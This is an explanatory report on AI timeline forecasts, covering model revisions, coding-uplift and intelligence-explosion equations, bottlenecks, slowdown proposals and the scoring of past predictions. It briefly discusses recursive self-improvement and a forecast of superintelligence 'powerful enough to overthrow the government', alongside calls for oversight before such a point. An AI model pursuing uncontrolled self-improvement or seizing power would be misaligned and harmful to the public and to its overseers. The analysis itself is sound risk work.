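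The first version still used METR's time horizons to estimate when the AC would arrive, and the result still depended heavily on the shape of the curve. With Kokotajlo's parameters, switching from an accelerating curve to a constant doubling time delayed the AC by five years, to 2034. Also using the faster doubling time of about four months brought the date forward to 2030.

The group has revised its forecasts four times since it published *AI 2027*, counting the new model itself. The table sorts the causes.

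| Revision | Main change | New data | Changed model or judgement | Changed definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Superhuman coder 3 to 5 years later | Slower growth in 80% horizons than expected | Less help from early automation, slower growth of inputs, limits on experiments | AC became the main milestone, but this comparison uses the old one |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's AC median from late 2029 to mid-2028 | New METR tasks, three new models | Shorter horizon required for AC | None |
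| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Staff surveys, revenue | Two new ways to locate AC, time to retrain models | Dates now assume no deliberate slowdown |
| November 2026 | Lifland's SAR median from about 2030 to 2027 | METR's assessment of Anthropic | Simple extrapolations, simulations filtered to match METR's estimate | SAR became the main milestone |

The December shift came mostly from changes to the model rather than from disappointing AI progress. With Lifland's median parameters, the forecast date for the superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. The group attributes about two of those five years to AI having a smaller effect on research before coding is fully automated, one year to the compute that experiments need, and one to slower projected growth in compute and staff. Updated parameters account for the remaining year, including 0.6 years because horizons had grown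 more slowly than Lifland expected.

The forecasts changed in April 2026 mainly because of new data. AI Futures Project added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, and switched to METR's enlarged set of tasks. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also decided that an AC would need an 80% horizon of one year instead of three. At four months per doubling, this moves his forecast about six months earlier, which is a third of his total shift. The definition of an AC had not changed, but Opus 4.6 had impressed Kokotajlo and he revised his view of what horizon the definition implied. Someone else could use the same definition and decide that it implies a longer horizon.

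### The August model of coding uplift

The difficulty of choosing the right horizon was one reason why Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, turned to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they assume that the excess over 1 grows exponentially. The time until the AC is then

*d* × log₂[(*U*ₐ − 1) / (*U*₀ − 1)]

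where *U*₀ is the current uplift, *U*ₐ is the uplift that corresponds to an AC, and *d* is the time in which the excess doubles. Kokotajlo's medians were 2, 20 and five months. The excess must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

The next table keeps the target at 20 and changes the other two numbers. Anthropic's staff surveys suggested that uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The group corrected the resulting doubling time to 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview had arrived ahead of the long-term trend. Kokotajlo treated 1.04, the low result from METR's second trial with programmers, as roughly the lowest plausible value.

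| Current uplift | Doubling time | Time to AC | Date of AC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | 5 months | 45 months | Spring 2030 |
| 2 | 5 months | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 15 months | November 2027 |
| 4 | 3.5 months | 9 months | May 2027 |

The dates span three years, mostly because forecasters disagree about how useful AI already is. Usefulness is still a better measure than time horizons, for which forecasters disagree about the present value, the target and the shape of the curve.

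The group's third way to locate the AC is to guess what revenue a company would have when it first built one. The leading AI company's annualised revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the guess implies a score on the index. Kokotajlo found it striking that the methods based on horizons, uplift and revenue gave him nearly the same date, and he became slightly more confident. But he had chosen the parameters for all three himself. The group says it tried not to look at results while choosing parameters, but concedes that it may have been subconsciously biased towards its existing views. Lifland did see the results of the simple uplift model before he set his uplift parameters.

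### The November forecast

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their dates much further in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, five days after METR's assessment of Anthropic. All six authors now think a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) will probably arrive in 2027, and they give a 35–65% chance that TED-AI will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. In August, Kokotajlo, whose dates were the earliest in the group, had given a SAR only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

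METR's assessment was the biggest reason, although Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The group took METR's estimates to mean that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be.

A factor of 1.7 for the whole company implies a much larger one for its researchers. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) considers a doubling in the growth rate of effective compute, which comes from more training compute and better methods. If each used to supply half of the growth and training compute keeps its old pace, methods must improve three times as fast. Cotra puts the factor at two to three.

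Better methods in turn require both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If these matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labour, so labour must become four to nine times as productive. Cotra allows for ideas getting harder to find and estimates a factor of about 10, close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff reported. Her result depends on weighting labour and compute equally. If labour had an exponent of 0.7 instead of 0.5, it would need to become only about three to five times as productive, before any allowance for harder ideas. Cotra now works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

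Lifland and colleagues used six methods to turn the new evidence into dates for a SAR.

The simplest model extrapolates research taste. The group places AI on the range of skill among human researchers and assumes that it will keep improving at the recent pace, with no further acceleration, until it matches the best of them. That happens in July or September 2027, depending on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty in the parameters. The weak point is the measurement of taste. In August, Lifland and colleagues cited preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts, but only on tasks with checkable answers.

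A second calculation assumes that the speed-up Anthropic's staff report in their own work will grow exponentially, and gives a date of mid-2028. The group thinks that growth may be faster than exponential, but also that the staff may overstate how much AI helps them.

The group also extrapolated Anthropic's R&D Automation Index and got a date of late 2027. Anthropic had found no fully autonomous work in any area it measured, so the group had to predict the highest level from growth at the lower ones. Like the previous two methods, this one leaves out any speedup from automation.

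Another method measures how much AI's effect on software research grows with each additional point on the capabilities index. The growth factor per point has been rising, and the group extends that rise in a straight line. This gives a date of December 2027 if the staff's reports are accurate, or July 2027 if AI contributed nothing meaningful a year ago and all the speed-up has come since.

The group used a toy model from Davidson for the fifth estimate. It predicts superintelligence in about a year, which would put a SAR sometime in 2027, but only if AI can keep accelerating its own progress through software alone.

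Finally, the group kept only the AI Futures Model simulations in which AI multiplied the pace of progress by about 1.7 in November 2026. The median date for a SAR in these simulations is February 2027, the earliest of all. They usually start with better research taste than the simple extrapolation assumes, and they include further automation. If the group also requires a factor of 1.2 in May 2026, the date moves later, because a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower than the growth in most of these simulations.

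The six results run from February 2027 to mid-2028, but they are far from independent, because they draw mainly on one company's data and two of them use the same staff reports. If METR has overestimated AI's contribution, or if Anthropic's recent pace was temporary, several of the dates are too early for the same reason.

### A result the model had given less than 4%

The group points out that its model did not predict this. In August, even the most aggressive set of parameters, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance that progress would be at least 1.7 times as fast by November. Other forecasters did no better. According to Mowshowitz, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to make progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast this year.

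One such surprise should reduce confidence in a model but doesn't refute it, since events with a 4% chance do happen. Suppose a reader was 80% confident in the August model and 20% confident in a rival model that gave such an acceleration a 30% chance (invented figures). If the reader accepts METR's estimate, their confidence in the August model falls to about 35%.

The reader could also doubt METR's estimate of 1.7, which is the middle of a wide range. At the low end, AI's contribution is only about 1.24, which is within the range Greenblatt expected. Someone who trusted the August model should therefore have settled on a figure somewhat below 1.7. Filtering for 1.7 ignores the uncertainty in the estimate.

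Filtering has another drawback. If the group ran 10,000 simulations with Kokotajlo's August parameters, fewer than 400 would reach 1.7 by November. The February 2027 median would then come from combinations of parameter values that the forecasters had considered unlikely three months earlier. If the model's structure is right and only the parameters were wrong, filtering is a legitimate way to correct them. If the structure is wrong, the filter picks extreme values that compensate for the error in November 2026 but may not do so in 2027.

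Lifland and colleagues examined both the parameters and the structure of the model to find out why the forecast missed, but say they could not reach strong conclusions. Part of the cause may be how they treated reports from inside Anthropic. In August Kokotajlo knew that Anthropic staff had reported a fourfold coding uplift, but he used a factor of 2. The discount was reasonable after METR's trial had shown programmers misjudging their own speed, but it now looks too large.

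The model can still support conditional claims. If AI contributes a factor of 1.7 and its research taste keeps improving, several different calculations, including some that don't use the model, lead to full automation of AI research in 2027. The model also helps show which assumptions matter most, such as the shape of the horizon curve or the need for experiment compute. But it can't justify precise probabilities. A forecaster who was this surprised in November should allow for a similar surprise next year, in either direction. The group's 35–65% range for TED-AI covers only the differences between its members' estimates.

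### Criticism of the November dates

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the group's revision but thinks it goes too far. He puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 below 50%, but not far below. Unless there is a slowdown, he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He complains that many forecasters are only now accepting what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months. That criticism applies to the August discount, but outsiders had good reason to wait for someone other than the companies to examine the data.

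Naam calculates that *AI 2027* overstated the length of real research tasks AI can handle by a factor of more than 100. Most of this criticism applies only to the older models, since the November model relies much less on time horizons. But his broader point that tests with checkable answers overstate performance on real work also applies to the November model, because the available evidence on AI's research taste comes from such tests.

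Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the recent acceleration. They leave open how much came from AI. METR, which saw Anthropic's internal figures, doubts that inputs explain why the acceleration has lasted. If the economists are closer to right, AI's contribution is below 1.7 and the filtered simulations are the wrong ones to use.

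Even people who accept the factor of 1.7 can doubt that the trend will continue as far as a SAR. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, says AI is much better at AI research than he had realised and is improving faster, so he now expects full automation sooner. He thinks the speed-up so far rules out the view that a shortage of compute for experiments would keep AI labour from helping much. But that shortage could still limit the speed-up later, when much more AI labour competes for the same chips.

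## From AGI to superintelligence

Many forecasters who expect AGI soon also expect superintelligence within a year or two of it. They reason that once AI can do AI research, each system will help build a better one, and progress will accelerate. They call the period between the two milestones "takeoff".

In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine far better than the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine "could design even better machines", and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Toby Ord quotes the passage in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Good's conclusion needs another premise, because if each machine is much harder to improve than the one before, progress can slow down even while every generation surpasses its predecessor.

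### The equation behind the argument

Tom Davidson and his co-authors put Good's idea into equations by adapting an economic model of innovation. Their model tracks the efficiency of AI software, not its intelligence. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. In the model's simplest form, AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed.

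Let *S* be the level of the software and *E* the total research effort that has gone into it so far. The model assumes that

*S* = *E*ʳ

and that the effort added each month is proportional to *S*. The exponent *r* measures how much improvement extra effort buys.

To double *S*, researchers must multiply *E* by 2^(1/*r*). The next doubling requires the same multiplication from a starting point that is already 2^(1/*r*) times higher, so it takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much new effort. But there are now twice as many AI researchers to supply it. Each doubling therefore takes

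2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the one before.

If *r* is 1.5, each doubling needs 1.59 times as much effort as the last. The workforce has also doubled, so each doubling takes 79% as long as the last. If *r* is 0.7, each doubling needs 2.69 times as much effort and takes 135% as long, even with twice the workforce. The table assumes that the first doubling takes four months, an invented figure.

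| *r* | Time per doubling, compared with the last | Five doublings | Ten doublings | Endless doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 79% | 13 months | 17 months | 19 months |
| 1 | 100% | 20 months | 40 months | Never complete |
| 0.7 | 135% | 3.3 years | 18 years | Never complete |

In the top row, the times shrink so fast that their sum is finite, so the model gives infinitely good software after 19 months. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes this will happen. Proponents claim only that the curve might describe a large part of the rise before some limit stops it.

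An *r* below 1 doesn't rule out a short takeoff either. If automation initially sped up research enough for software efficiency to double in two weeks, ten doublings, or about a thousandfold improvement, would take a little over two years even at *r* = 0.7.

The model also doesn't show how gains in efficiency would lead to superintelligence. They could provide a thousand times as many AI researchers of the same quality without producing one system far beyond the best humans. Ord calls this process a "labour explosion" and regards it as something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on making itself more intelligent. Nobody knows how many doublings separate AGI from superintelligence, so even an exact value of *r* would not give a date.

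Davidson's 2023 model started from an earlier point, when AI could do a fifth of all human jobs, weighted by economic value. According to *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, he expected AI to be able to do all of them about three years later, and to become significantly superhuman within another year.

### Estimates of *r*

Nobody can observe *r* directly, but if research effort and software efficiency have both grown at steady rates, *r* is the logarithmic growth rate of efficiency divided by that of effort. Tom Cunningham of METR and eight co-authors use this method in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They assume that efficiency and effort both triple every year, so their *r* is 1, which is the dividing line.

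Other plausible inputs give very different answers. They list estimates of yearly efficiency gains that include 2.5-fold for pre-training at the largest scale, 3-fold for pre-training in general, and 3.5-fold and 10-fold for all methods together. Effort is no easier to measure, because it combines staff, whose numbers at leading laboratories have grown two- to threefold a year, with the computing power for experiments and running AI agents.

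| Yearly gain in efficiency | *r* if effort doubles each year | *r* if it triples | *r* if it grows fivefold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 3-fold | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 3.5-fold | 1.8 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| 10-fold | 3.3 | 2.1 | 1.4 |

The fivefold column is hypothetical, but effort may now be growing that fast. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute spent on internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Proponents of the explosion argument think the historical record shows that software improves faster than research effort grows, which would put *r* above 1. They may be right, but the table shows that a different choice of inputs can easily put *r* below 1.

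### How strong the feedback is today

The simple model assumes that AI does all the research. While people still do much of it, doubling software efficiency less than doubles research effort. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask whether AI could keep speeding up its own progress today if staff, training compute and other outside inputs stopped growing. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration.

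By their figures, doubling efficiency raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) by about 4.5 points. If *r* is 1, the acceleration sustains itself only if those 4.5 points double research effort, which requires roughly 15% more effort per point. To estimate the actual gain per point, they start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI helped engineers at all. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. Anthropic staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity this spring, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Each doubling of efficiency would then raise research effort only about 1.5-fold.

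They conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough", though the loops appear to be getting stronger. They also think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, which would put the true figure below 9%. But the conclusion depends heavily on *r*. If efficiency improves tenfold a year and effort triples, *r* is 2.1 and the threshold drops to about 7%, so 9% is already enough. In a research note for METR (2026), Cunningham and Parker Whitfill describe the calculation as very loose and a first draft, and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

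The paper also predates METR's assessment of Anthropic, in which staff reported twice the productivity gain they had reported for Claude Mythos 5. If the gain doubled over fewer than about 4.5 ECI points, its growth rate would exceed the 15% threshold. Labour is only one input to research, and the staff polls are weak evidence, but they suggest the 9% average since early 2025 may understate the recent rate.

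In *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, Naam calculates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, while Cunningham's figures imply that it would have to be only about 1.7 times stronger. These estimates are too far apart to support a confident claim about whether the loop could sustain itself.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a model in which productive researchers can make AI improve quickly without any self-amplification. In the model, self-amplification can also begin before progress visibly speeds up, and it can end later as further improvements become harder to find. The doubled pace at Anthropic therefore doesn't show whether an intelligence explosion has started or ever will.

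Before this year's evidence, forecasters put the chance of a large acceleration well below 50%. In a pilot study that METR published in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its own successor autonomously.

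Clark also joined Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and others on a paper published in September 2026. According to Exame's report on the paper, some tentative extrapolations suggest that AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. This is closer to a forecast of when a takeoff would start than of when it would end.

### Experiments need computing power

A million AI researchers sharing one stock of chips would spend much of their time waiting to test their ideas. Epoch AI estimates that about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside final training runs.

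If labour and experiment compute matter equally and the number of chips is fixed, doubling the number of AI researchers raises useful effort only 1.41-fold. At *r* = 1.5, each doubling of the software then takes 12% longer than the last, whereas without the compute constraint it would take 21% less time. Progress would accelerate only if *r* exceeded 2.

One reply is that more efficient software also lets the same chips run more experiments. This helps a lot if small experiments are informative, but much less if researchers have to try a method on a very large model to learn whether it works. *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, an essay in Situational Awareness by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, lists experiment compute among several plausible bottlenecks but concludes that none is sufficient to "definitively slow things down". METR saw no sign at Anthropic that experiment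 compute would become a bottleneck within a year. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how well labour can replace experiment compute, but their results were inconclusive, so both sides are relying mostly on judgement.

Training compute may also limit progress. Many past improvements helped mainly at large scale, so new methods may be of little use until developers have more chips. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which capability is training compute *T* multiplied by the smaller of *T* and algorithm quality *A*. With *T* at 100, raising *A* from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising it further has no effect.

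### Some work resists automation

AI may also improve only part of the software. If training consists of two processes that each use half of the compute, even an unlimited improvement in one of them makes the whole at most twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "growth spurt", because progress stalls unless AI starts to improve the other process too. Some components also have natural limits. For example, code that already uses 50% of the chips' capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

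*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. If the robot can reach only the low branches, it will soon pick everything there, and people must still climb for the rest.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel draws the opposite lesson from low-hanging fruit. In a passage quoted in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, he argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics at which models suddenly became very good, because persistence and wide knowledge bring many easy gains in both. The resemblance is only partial, because a program can check a proof in minutes, while a new training method may need weeks of experiments, and the result may not hold on a larger model.

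Even if an intelligence explosion happens, it could stay narrow, because the loop only requires AI to be good at improving AI, whereas superintelligence covers nearly all cognitive tasks. Cunningham and colleagues think acceleration is more likely to come first in work that is easy to check, such as programming and mathematics. They add that discoveries from a narrow acceleration, such as a method that lets models learn from very few examples, could still help in other areas.

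The forecast of rapid progress across many fields may depend on a more efficient learning algorithm. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes the sequence that optimists about fast progress expect. AI first automates coding and AI research. Within months it produces enough artificial data and practice environments to develop a learning algorithm as efficient as the human brain's, and then it learns other fields with little data from people. Practice environments have worked well before. DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours by playing against itself. But chess, unlike medicine and management, has exact rules that a computer can simulate. If AI research fails to produce the efficient learning algorithm, the models will need real-world data in each new field, which takes time to collect.

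### Ideas get harder to find

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the one before, and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Sceptics treat this as evidence against an intelligence explosion.

The fact that ideas get harder to find is weaker evidence against an explosion than it seems, because this also happens in the explosive version of the model. At *r* = 1.5, each doubling takes 59% more effort than the last, but progress still accelerates because the AI workforce doubles. Rising effort counts against an explosion only if it rises faster than the supply of AI labour. Studies of older industries, from agriculture to semiconductors, show that steady progress has needed ever more researchers, but they can't settle the question because in none of those industries did the product do the research.

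### Training runs and physical tests take time

In the table above, the tenth doubling at *r* = 1.5 takes only two weeks. If developers must train a new model to benefit from an improvement, and training takes two months, they can't complete the loop that fast. Building chip factories, running laboratory experiments and testing with real users take even longer.

Ord calls this delay the generation time and centres his analysis on it. He shows that capability cannot go to infinity at a finite date unless the generation time rapidly approaches zero. With a fixed generation time, growth can still be faster than exponential if each cycle brings a larger gain than the last.

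This is a good argument against the infinities in the equations but a much weaker one against a short takeoff. If doublings sped up until each took one month and then stayed at that pace, software efficiency would still grow about 4,000-fold a year. Developers can also use some improvements, such as better tools around an existing model, without a new training run. The delay matters more for goals that need physical experiments, but superintelligence is usually defined in terms of cognitive work.

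### Cotra's extrapolation

On 6 November 2026, the day after METR published its assessment, Ajeya Cotra argued that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Her argument starts from a measured speed-up, whereas her 2020 model had pointed to a much later date.

Cotra starts from METR's findings and from her own inference that AI makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive. She compares this gain to working in a bubble where ten days pass for every day outside. A team ten times as large would be worth less than this speedup, because people in large teams duplicate each other's work and wait for each other to finish.

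Cotra argues that AI's contribution must keep rising to sustain this pace, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner while the human workforce grows no faster than before. She thinks it will rise, and that the reasonable default is to expect better models to speed up researchers more and more. If AI's contribution rises by more than is needed to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, progress accelerates again and better models arrive sooner.

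How soon this leads to superintelligence depends on how much each advance speeds up further progress. The next table illustrates this with invented rates and is not Cotra's calculation. It starts at twice the old pace, so progress that used to take a year takes six months. Each time that much progress is made, the pace rises by a fixed percentage.

| Rise in pace after each year's worth of progress | Progress in the next 12 months, in years at the old pace | Time until the pace becomes infinite |
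|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | Never |
| 20% | 2.2 | 36 months |
| 40% | 2.6 | 21 months |
| 100% | Unlimited | 12 months |

A forecaster can accept METR's factor of two and still belong in any of these rows, because METR estimated only how fast Anthropic is moving. The extrapolation depends on how quickly that speed is increasing, and a few models finished between July and October provide little evidence of that.

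Cotra calls the extrapolation naive and says the tenfold figure is very uncertain and could plausibly be much higher or lower. She had not seen the unredacted report. According to Mother Jones, she also agreed with critics that the debate most urgently needs "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence".

Some of that evidence has since come from OpenAI, and it points the other way. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI, using a measure similar to METR's, found only a small increase in the rate at which its models improve, although many of its employees use AI worth tens of thousands of dollars a day. If heavy use of AI has barely changed the pace at OpenAI, the doubling at Anthropic may owe more to Anthropic's own circumstances than Cotra assumes. OpenAI may also be some months behind. Until there are comparable data from both companies, forecasters should take the possibility of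 superintelligence within a year seriously, but one company's doubled pace is too little evidence to make it the expected outcome.

Paul Christiano, who helped invent one of the standard methods for training chatbots and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, comes close to Cotra's date. In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Patel's summary of Christiano's view: if nothing slows down, there is a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will arrive within a year.

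### What a deliberate slowdown would do to the dates

Christiano wants people to prevent his condition from being met. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) argues that developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security and oversight to stop later when they need to. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for all the leading laboratories to slow down. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed.

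The effect on dates depends on the kind of slowdown. A one-year halt before takeoff delays every later milestone by about a year, or somewhat less if companies keep installing chips during the halt and can train larger models when they resume. Ord mentions another option, a limit on how much capabilities may increase per month. If regulators allowed one doubling of software efficiency every four months, ten doublings at *r* = 1.5 would take 40 months instead of 17. At *r* = 0.7, the limit would change nothing, because every doubling after the first would already take longer than four months. Such limits therefore have the largest effect in the scenarios with the earliest dates.

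Restraint by a single company would achieve less. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* presents a model in which improvements that spread between organisations can make the whole field self-amplifying even if no single organisation is. Christiano also worries that someone could steal the models, or the techniques for building them, from a laboratory that had paused. Progress could also slow without any agreement. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and if takeoff needs more computing power, this alone would delay it.

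Someone might accept Christiano's estimate of one in three but also see a 40% chance (an invented figure) of a slowdown strong enough to prevent superintelligence within the year. They would then put the overall chance at 20%, which is 60% of one in three.

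## How past forecasts scored and when a revision is justified

Nobody can score an AGI forecast until AGI arrives or the predicted date passes. But AGI forecasters have also predicted test scores, time horizons and revenue, and enough time has passed to score many of those predictions.

### Forecasts against outcomes

The oldest large set of scored forecasts comes from the 2022 forecasting tournament. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers when the Institute scored them. Superforecasters had given an average chance of 9.7% to the results that AI systems later achieved on four tests of mathematics, academic knowledge and reading, and domain experts had given 24.6%. The biggest surprise was AI's gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, to which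 superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be far cheaper by 2024 than it was and overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, so they were not cautious about technology in general.

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026), a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, also finds that people tended to underestimate AI progress over the past 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most and experts somewhat less, while company leaders were a little too optimistic. He estimates that what the leaders expected within six months took six to eighteen months.

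Other groups did better, or erred in the opposite direction. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores a survey by the website AI Digest, whose 421 participants came mostly from the site's newsletter and social media. Half of the participants expected HLMI by 2030. On Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025* (2024), the 15 people who had answered by an early point guessed far too high. The table adds forecasts by the LEAP panel, including one about LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of hard programming problems, from Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The figures for *AI 2027* come from AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026).

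| Measure and date | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | Metaculus, 15 people | 65.7% | 40.7% |
| | AI Digest survey | 40% | 40.7% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| FrontierMath, 2030 | LEAP experts | 75% | 94% by September 2026 |
| | Public | 50% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2026 | LEAP experts | 14% | At least 33% |
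| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | LEAP experts | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| | Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| | Public | 3 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | *AI 2027* | 85% | 74.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | AI Digest survey | 88% | 80.9% |
| Run rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | AI Digest survey | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
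| Run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Faulty tests partly explain some of these misses. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) puts the share of faulty problems before the June 2026 correction at 42%, so the experts' forecast of 75% may have been unreachable on the old version. The 94% is for the corrected version. But models had already passed Todd's forecast of 32% on the old version, a year early, so the correction doesn't explain his miss. OpenAI's later audit of SWE-bench Verified implied that a model solving only the sound problems would score at most 84%. The forecasts of 85% and 88% were above that, so falling short of them is weak evidence of slow progress.

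A reader of the Institute's post pointed out that the LiveCodeBench result rests on only 15 hard problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The experts' median forecast corresponds to about two, so they were off by about three problems. Todd gives a higher result, 53% by the end of 2025, perhaps because he used a different set of problems.

Todd's ranking of the groups is less certain than his finding that most of them underestimated the pace of progress. Superforecasters came out slightly ahead of experts on the time horizon, and in the Forecasting Research Institute's latest wave they expected an eight-hour horizon at 80% success in 2028, while experts expected it in 2030. Todd argued in early 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. Most of his measures come from mathematics, programming and revenue, where AI has advanced fastest. He reports his own misses, including a revenue forecast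 that now looks too high.

He says he forecast progress that was too slow because of two mistakes. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a rate halfway between that trend and the older, slower one. He also treated a rise from 2% to 4% on a test as a small step. Near the bottom of an S-shaped curve, equal gains in ability multiply the score by about the same factor, so another gain of that size would raise it to about 8%, not 6%.

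Forecasters in the AI Digest survey also gave ranges that should contain the outcome 80% of the time. For SWE-bench Verified, 87% of the ranges contained it, but for revenue only 58% did. The forecasters judged their uncertainty fairly well on the benchmark but were far too confident about revenue.

### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

AI Futures Project calculated that progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in the *AI 2027* scenario, averaged over categories of prediction. Averaging the 15 individual predictions instead gives 75%, but seven of those concern compute, which mostly grew on schedule. The scenario's takeoff spans 2027, from 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, these become 32 and 51 months, so the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

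The measures behind the overall pace differ widely, and the differences grew in 2026. In the scenario, AI speeds up AI software research 1.9-fold by the end of 2026. METR's findings imply that AI has sped up Anthropic's overall progress about 1.7-fold. The effect on software research alone should be larger, so actual progress has probably caught up with the scenario on this measure. Revenue is ahead of the scenario, which gave the leading company $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion by Todd's figures. Time horizons are far behind. A model trajectory matching the scenario reaches an 80% horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. METR measured three hours for Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April, so reaching 120 hours would take more than five doublings in about eight months.

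Company leaders have made forecasts that proved wrong. Elon Musk said in 2020 that AI vastly smarter than humans was less than five years away, and in April 2024 he gave an estimate of two years. Both periods have passed without such a system. In January 2026, according to Observer (2026), Dario Amodei projected that AI was 6 to 12 months from handling most software engineering from start to finish. That range runs from July 2026 to January 2027. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents still failed at more than half of the company's own research tasks of two to four hours.

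A two-year scorecard of *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series, marks as wrong his prediction that secret algorithms would give American laboratories a lasting lead, because Chinese models were only about three to six months behind. It also puts AI revenue well short of the roughly $100 billion a year he predicted. By Todd's count, OpenAI and Anthropic together reached that level in July, so he may have been wrong mainly about the timing.

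Much older forecasts failed by decades. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted another founder, Marvin Minsky, as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, though Minsky disputed the quotation. Programs of that time could prove theorems and play draughts, and it seemed natural that other abilities would follow. Today's forecasters can use measured trends, which Simon didn't have, but they still have to infer general ability from success at well-defined problems, the same inference that failed in the earlier forecasts.

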